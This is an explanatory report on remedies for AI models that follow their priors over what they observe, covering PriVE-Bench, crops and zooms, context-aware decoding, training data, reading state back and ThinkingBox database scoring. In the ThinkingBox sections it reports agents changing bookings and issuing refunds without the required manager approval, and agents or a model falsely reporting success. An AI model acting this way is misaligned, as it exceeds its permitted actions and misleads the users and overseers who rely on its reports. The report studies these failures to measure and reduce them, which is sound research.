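The most effective remedies either change what the model receives or check its work outside the model. Hiding gene names made agents far more likely to follow reversed data, and giving a model a named way to report a failed tool call nearly eliminated dishonest answers. Telling a model to look carefully at a picture usually adds only a few points. Magnifying the relevant part helps some models and hurts others. Few of these experiments tested whether the remedy also makes a model easier to mislead.

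### More trust or better judgement

A model that believed every input would never override an observation, but it would also accept every false tool result. A remedy therefore has to reduce prior-following errors without making the model more likely to accept inputs it has grounds to reject.

Suppose a model follows 60% of the reliable inputs that contradict its prior and 40% of the false ones. Remedy A raises both rates by 20 points, while remedy B raises only the rate for reliable inputs, to 80%. If half of the contrary inputs are false, the model handles 60% of them correctly without a remedy, 60% with A and 70% with B. If only one in ten is false, the figures are 60%, 76% and 78%. Making a model trust its inputs more can therefore help when they are nearly always right, but an experiment that uses only reliable inputs cannot distinguish the two remedies, because the model would follow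 80% of those inputs with either one.

### PriVE-Bench

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested whether extra views of a picture help models answer against their priors. They first built PriVE-Bench, which contains 1,469 altered pictures and their ordinary counterparts. The alterations are of five kinds:

- An object lacks a part that people expect it to have.
- An object has an unusual number of parts, such as wings.
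- A fashion logo or monogram has a different design.
- A common object has an unusual feature, such as the wrong colour.
- A brain scan shows a tumour region copied from a different type of MRI scan, and the model has to judge whether the region matches its surroundings.

The table gives averages across the five kinds.

| Model | Correct, ordinary (%) | Correct, altered (%) | Usual answer, altered (%) |
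|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 68.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 |

The main prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking about the picture, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could. The scores therefore come from a stress test and do not measure how often the models would fail on neutral questions. The prompts also make the cause of a failure harder to identify. A model that gives the usual answer may be recalling it, or it may be relying on the prompt's text over the picture, which is closer to accepting a bad input.

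The averages also combine very different results. GPT-5's accuracy on counting fell from 93.2% on ordinary pictures to 15.1% on altered ones, but its accuracy on common objects rose from 72.6% to 85.1%. Gemma 3 12B scored 31.1% on ordinary brain scans and 66.8% on altered ones, which could happen if it reported a mismatch in most scans whether or not there was one.

### Paired images, boxes, crops and zooms

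In one experiment, the models received the ordinary and altered pictures together, under neutral labels, and had to compare them. In another, called PriVE-Tools, they received the altered picture with one of four aids. The question and the scoring stayed the same.

- A box marks the relevant part of the picture.
- A crop cuts out that part and magnifies it.
- A zoom panel keeps the whole picture and adds a magnified view of the part.
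- An outline traces the objects to be counted or the edge of the tumour.

The next table shows how results changed with each of the three aids available for every model and every kind of picture. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, then the change in the share of usual answers, both in percentage points.

| Model | Paired images | Crop | Zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +7.8 / −8.2 | +4.5 / −4.3 | +4.2 / −4.4 |
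| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 / −1.7 | +10.1 / −9.5 | +11.8 / −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +10.1 / −18.7 | −2.5 / +3.4 | −1.4 / +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +9.5 / −14.7 | −2.2 / +2.9 | −2.8 / +3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +4.4 / −3.3 | −2.4 / −0.8 | +0.5 / −5.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +4.0 / −4.2 | −5.7 / −2.8 | −8.3 / −1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −8.0 / +6.9 | −7.2 / +9.2 | −5.2 / +6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.4 / −9.4 | −1.6 / +3.6 | −0.7 / +2.8 |

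Pairing each image with a reference picture of the unaltered object helped seven of the eight models, mostly where they could compare a count, a design or a colour directly. But when the altered object lacked a part, accuracy fell by 17.4 points on average, and only GPT-5 improved. Seeing the complete object may have strengthened the models' expectation that the part was there. The method also needs a reference picture. A system monitoring a fixed scene might have one, but a user with a single photograph would not.

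Crops and zoom panels clearly helped only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Boxes raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average for those two models and lowered it by 6.1 for the open models, although the researchers did not finish all the runs with boxes. Outlines around the tumour raised accuracy by 14.3 points for the first two models and lowered it by 0.8 for the open models. Outlines around objects to be counted raised it by 0.7 points for the first two and lowered it by 6.5 for the open models.

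A model can give fewer usual answers without becoming more accurate. When given a crop of the image, InternVL3.5-38B gave fewer usual answers but also fewer correct ones, because its share of unclear or irrelevant answers rose by 8.5 percentage points.

No aid in PriVE-Tools improved counting on average. Removing or replacing the background helped a good deal in VLMBias, probably because it hid what the subject was. The prompt in PriVE-Bench already mentioned the usual fact, so hiding the rest of the object could not remove the expectation.

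PriVE-Tools provides little evidence on the second test. Sun, Tu and colleagues placed the aids around regions they already knew to be relevant, whereas a deployed agent would have to find those regions itself. They did not try misplaced boxes or crops, and the main comparison used only altered pictures. The results therefore do not show whether a misplaced crop would mislead a model, or whether a well-placed one would make it report anomalies that are not there.

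### Context-aware decoding

A developer can also change how a model turns its scores into an answer. Shi and colleagues proposed context-aware decoding in 2023, when models were more likely than today's to ignore a short passage. The method runs the model twice, once with the passage and once without it, and then combines the two scores for each possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with context − *a* × score without context

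The number *a* sets the strength of the correction. With *a* at 0.5, the sum might look like this:

| Answer | Score with context | Score without context | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × (−1.0) = 3.5 |
| Remembered | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

The model would normally give the remembered answer, which leads by 0.5. After the adjustment, the observed answer leads by 1.25.

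Context-aware decoding corrects for a model giving the evidence too little weight, which is one of the two faults we can distinguish with Bayes' rule. Without the passage, the observed answer scores 4.0 below the other answer. The passage shifts the difference by 3.5 in its favour, leaving it 0.5 behind. Context-aware decoding multiplies that shift by 1.5, which puts the observed answer ahead by 1.25 (−4.0 + 1.5 × 3.5 = 1.25). If a model already gave the evidence its full weight, the same correction would make it give the evidence too much.

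The adjustment can also make the model answer wrongly when its memory and the passage agree. Suppose the right answer scores 4.0 with or without the passage, and the passage mentions another name in passing, which raises that name's score from 0 to 3.0. After the adjustment, the right answer still scores 4.0, but the other name scores 4.5, so the model chooses it.

Context-aware decoding doesn't help with the second test, because its formula doesn't measure whether the passage is reliable. If the passage in the first example were false, the same numbers would move the model from a true answer to a false one. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 already follow a lone false sentence nearly every time, which leaves the method little room to increase their reliance on it.

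### Steering and altered training data

Changing a model's internal activity has the same problem. When Yu and colleagues reversed the output of one attention head in Pythia-1.4B, the model followed the context far more often. The context was a false statement about a capital city, so the result counts as a success on the first test but a failure on the second. When Yang and colleagues steered models the other way, away from false tool results, one model's accuracy with correct results fell sharply.

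Their finding that a model's internal activity differs between correct and false results from a code tool may be more useful for detecting errors. A classifier could read that activity and trigger a second calculation when a result looks doubtful, without pushing the model towards either answer.

Training can reward a model for reading its evidence if the evidence sometimes changes. Adding an edited copy of each document that supports a different answer makes it possible to distinguish a model that reads the document from one that answers from memory. The single-document training that Xu and colleagues studied could not do this. Longpre and colleagues tried this approach in 2021 by adding passages with swapped names to the training data, and their model gave remembered answers much less often. But the swapped names were false, so the training rewarded the model for believing false passages.

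A better training set would also include inputs the model should reject. For example, a question whose usual answer is A could appear in three versions, the third with a source that shows clear signs of damage.

| Version | Right answer | Model that recites | Model that believes everything | Model that weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable source supports A | A | A | A | A |
| Reliable source supports B | B | A | B | B |
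| Damaged source supports C | A, with a warning | A | C | A, with a warning |

Unlike the first two versions, the third can distinguish a model that reads carefully from one that accepts whatever it reads, provided that the signs of damage vary too much for the model to memorise. The closest evidence comes from Varlamov and colleagues, whose fine-tuning made Llama and Gemma models better at telling wrong tool results from correct ones but made a Mistral model reject more of both.

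### Reading the state back

An agent that changes something can check whether the change took effect. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

Reading the state back would expose this mistake:

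1. The agent sends the change to the booking system.
2. A separate call reads the booking again.
3. Ordinary code compares the special-requests field with the guest's request.
4. The agent reports success only if the two match.

The third step is safer when code performs it instead of the model, because a model whose prior favours success may misreport the result of the check, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the answer from its maths tool. The second call also has to read the stored record, because a response that merely repeats the agent's request would seem to confirm the change even if it never happened.

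Microsoft recommends that agents verify the state before reporting success, but it did not measure how many failures this prevents. This check shows only that the agent made the change it intended. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which under company policy needs a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that it was done. Checking the booking afterwards would have confirmed the deluxe room and the refund, but would not have revealed that the approval was missing.

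### Scoring the final state of a database

ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment for agents, catches both hotel errors because it compares the final records with a correct result fixed in advance. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* to test 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal company support. Every attempt starts from the same invented records. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools. It can complete the task in any way, but it passes only if the final database has no wrong, missing or extra changes.

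Each model attempted each task 20 times. The table shows five of the models, and one of them again after further training.

| Model | Average success per attempt (%) | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 453 | 38 |
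| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 60.8 | 446 | 107 |

Kimi K3 completed more tasks at least once than any other model, but it succeeded on every run for only 68 of them. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that an agent will complete the same task correctly again.

Most failures looked like successes. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent finished with a normal closing message. In 81%, it had also called a tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error, so a grader who looked only for these signs would have passed them. The database comparison showed wrong values in 78% of the failed attempts, unwanted extra changes in 43% and missing changes in 25%.

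These figures do not measure how often a prior overrode an observation. On average, 80% of a model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked, but others may have seen the error and not known how to fix it. The classification also checks for this category first, so the tool error may not have caused the failure.

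Checking the database can miss false reports to the user. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the score doesn't depend on what the agent says, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes. In the other 30, the score also depends on a required part of the final message, such as a warning to the guest that a quiet room was subject to availability. In live systems, nobody has written down the correct final state in advance, but a business can still check fixed rules, for example that no room change goes through without a recorded approval.

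### Training on the final state

The score from the database can also serve as a reward. Li, Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning on 187 tasks that were not in the test. The model attempted each task several times, and the training reinforced the attempts that did better than the others. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed every check, so a confident closing message earned nothing if the records were wrong.

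After 50 training steps, average success rose by nine points, and the number of tasks the model passed every time nearly tripled. Kundu and Milletari report that the trained model left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts at the hotel task. A general reluctance to act could explain that result but not the nine-point gain, because most of the test requires the agent to make changes.

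The training seems to have made existing abilities more reliable and added few new ones, since the number of tasks the model passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, notes that Microsoft has not published the 187 training tasks, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. It also notes that the documentation describes the test tasks as new tasks from the same kinds of workflow, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar work.

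The reward gives an agent a reason to notice a failed call, because assuming success leads to the wrong final state. But the study planted no plausible false results, so the agent had no reason to doubt one. This omission is serious for the second test, because Yang and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers can make a model accept false search results more often. Planting some false results in the training tasks, along with a way to detect them, would show whether rewards based on the final state have the same side effect.

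### When a second look helps

Crops, read-backs and repeated questions give the system another chance to catch an error. As with several readers of one scan, they help only insofar as the second look misses different cases from the first. If each look misses 30% of anomalies and the errors are independent, the second look catches 70% of what the first one missed. If the errors are as correlated as those in the chest X-ray study, it catches 38%. If the errors are identical, repeated looks catch nothing more.

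Asking a model to double-check its own answer leaves the picture, the weights and the prior unchanged, so the second answer should tend to have the same errors as the first. Double-checking barely helped on VLMBias. Cropping changes the picture but not the weights, which may be why the same crop helped Claude Sonnet 4 and not Gemma. Asking another model changes the weights, but that model may have learned the same priors from similar data.

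The agent that made nightly backups shows why the choice of a second check matters. Rereading its log would only repeat the original mistake. Listing the files on the storage system would give a result that didn't depend on what the agent had expected. Restoring one of the files and comparing it with the original would also catch a backup that exists but is damaged.
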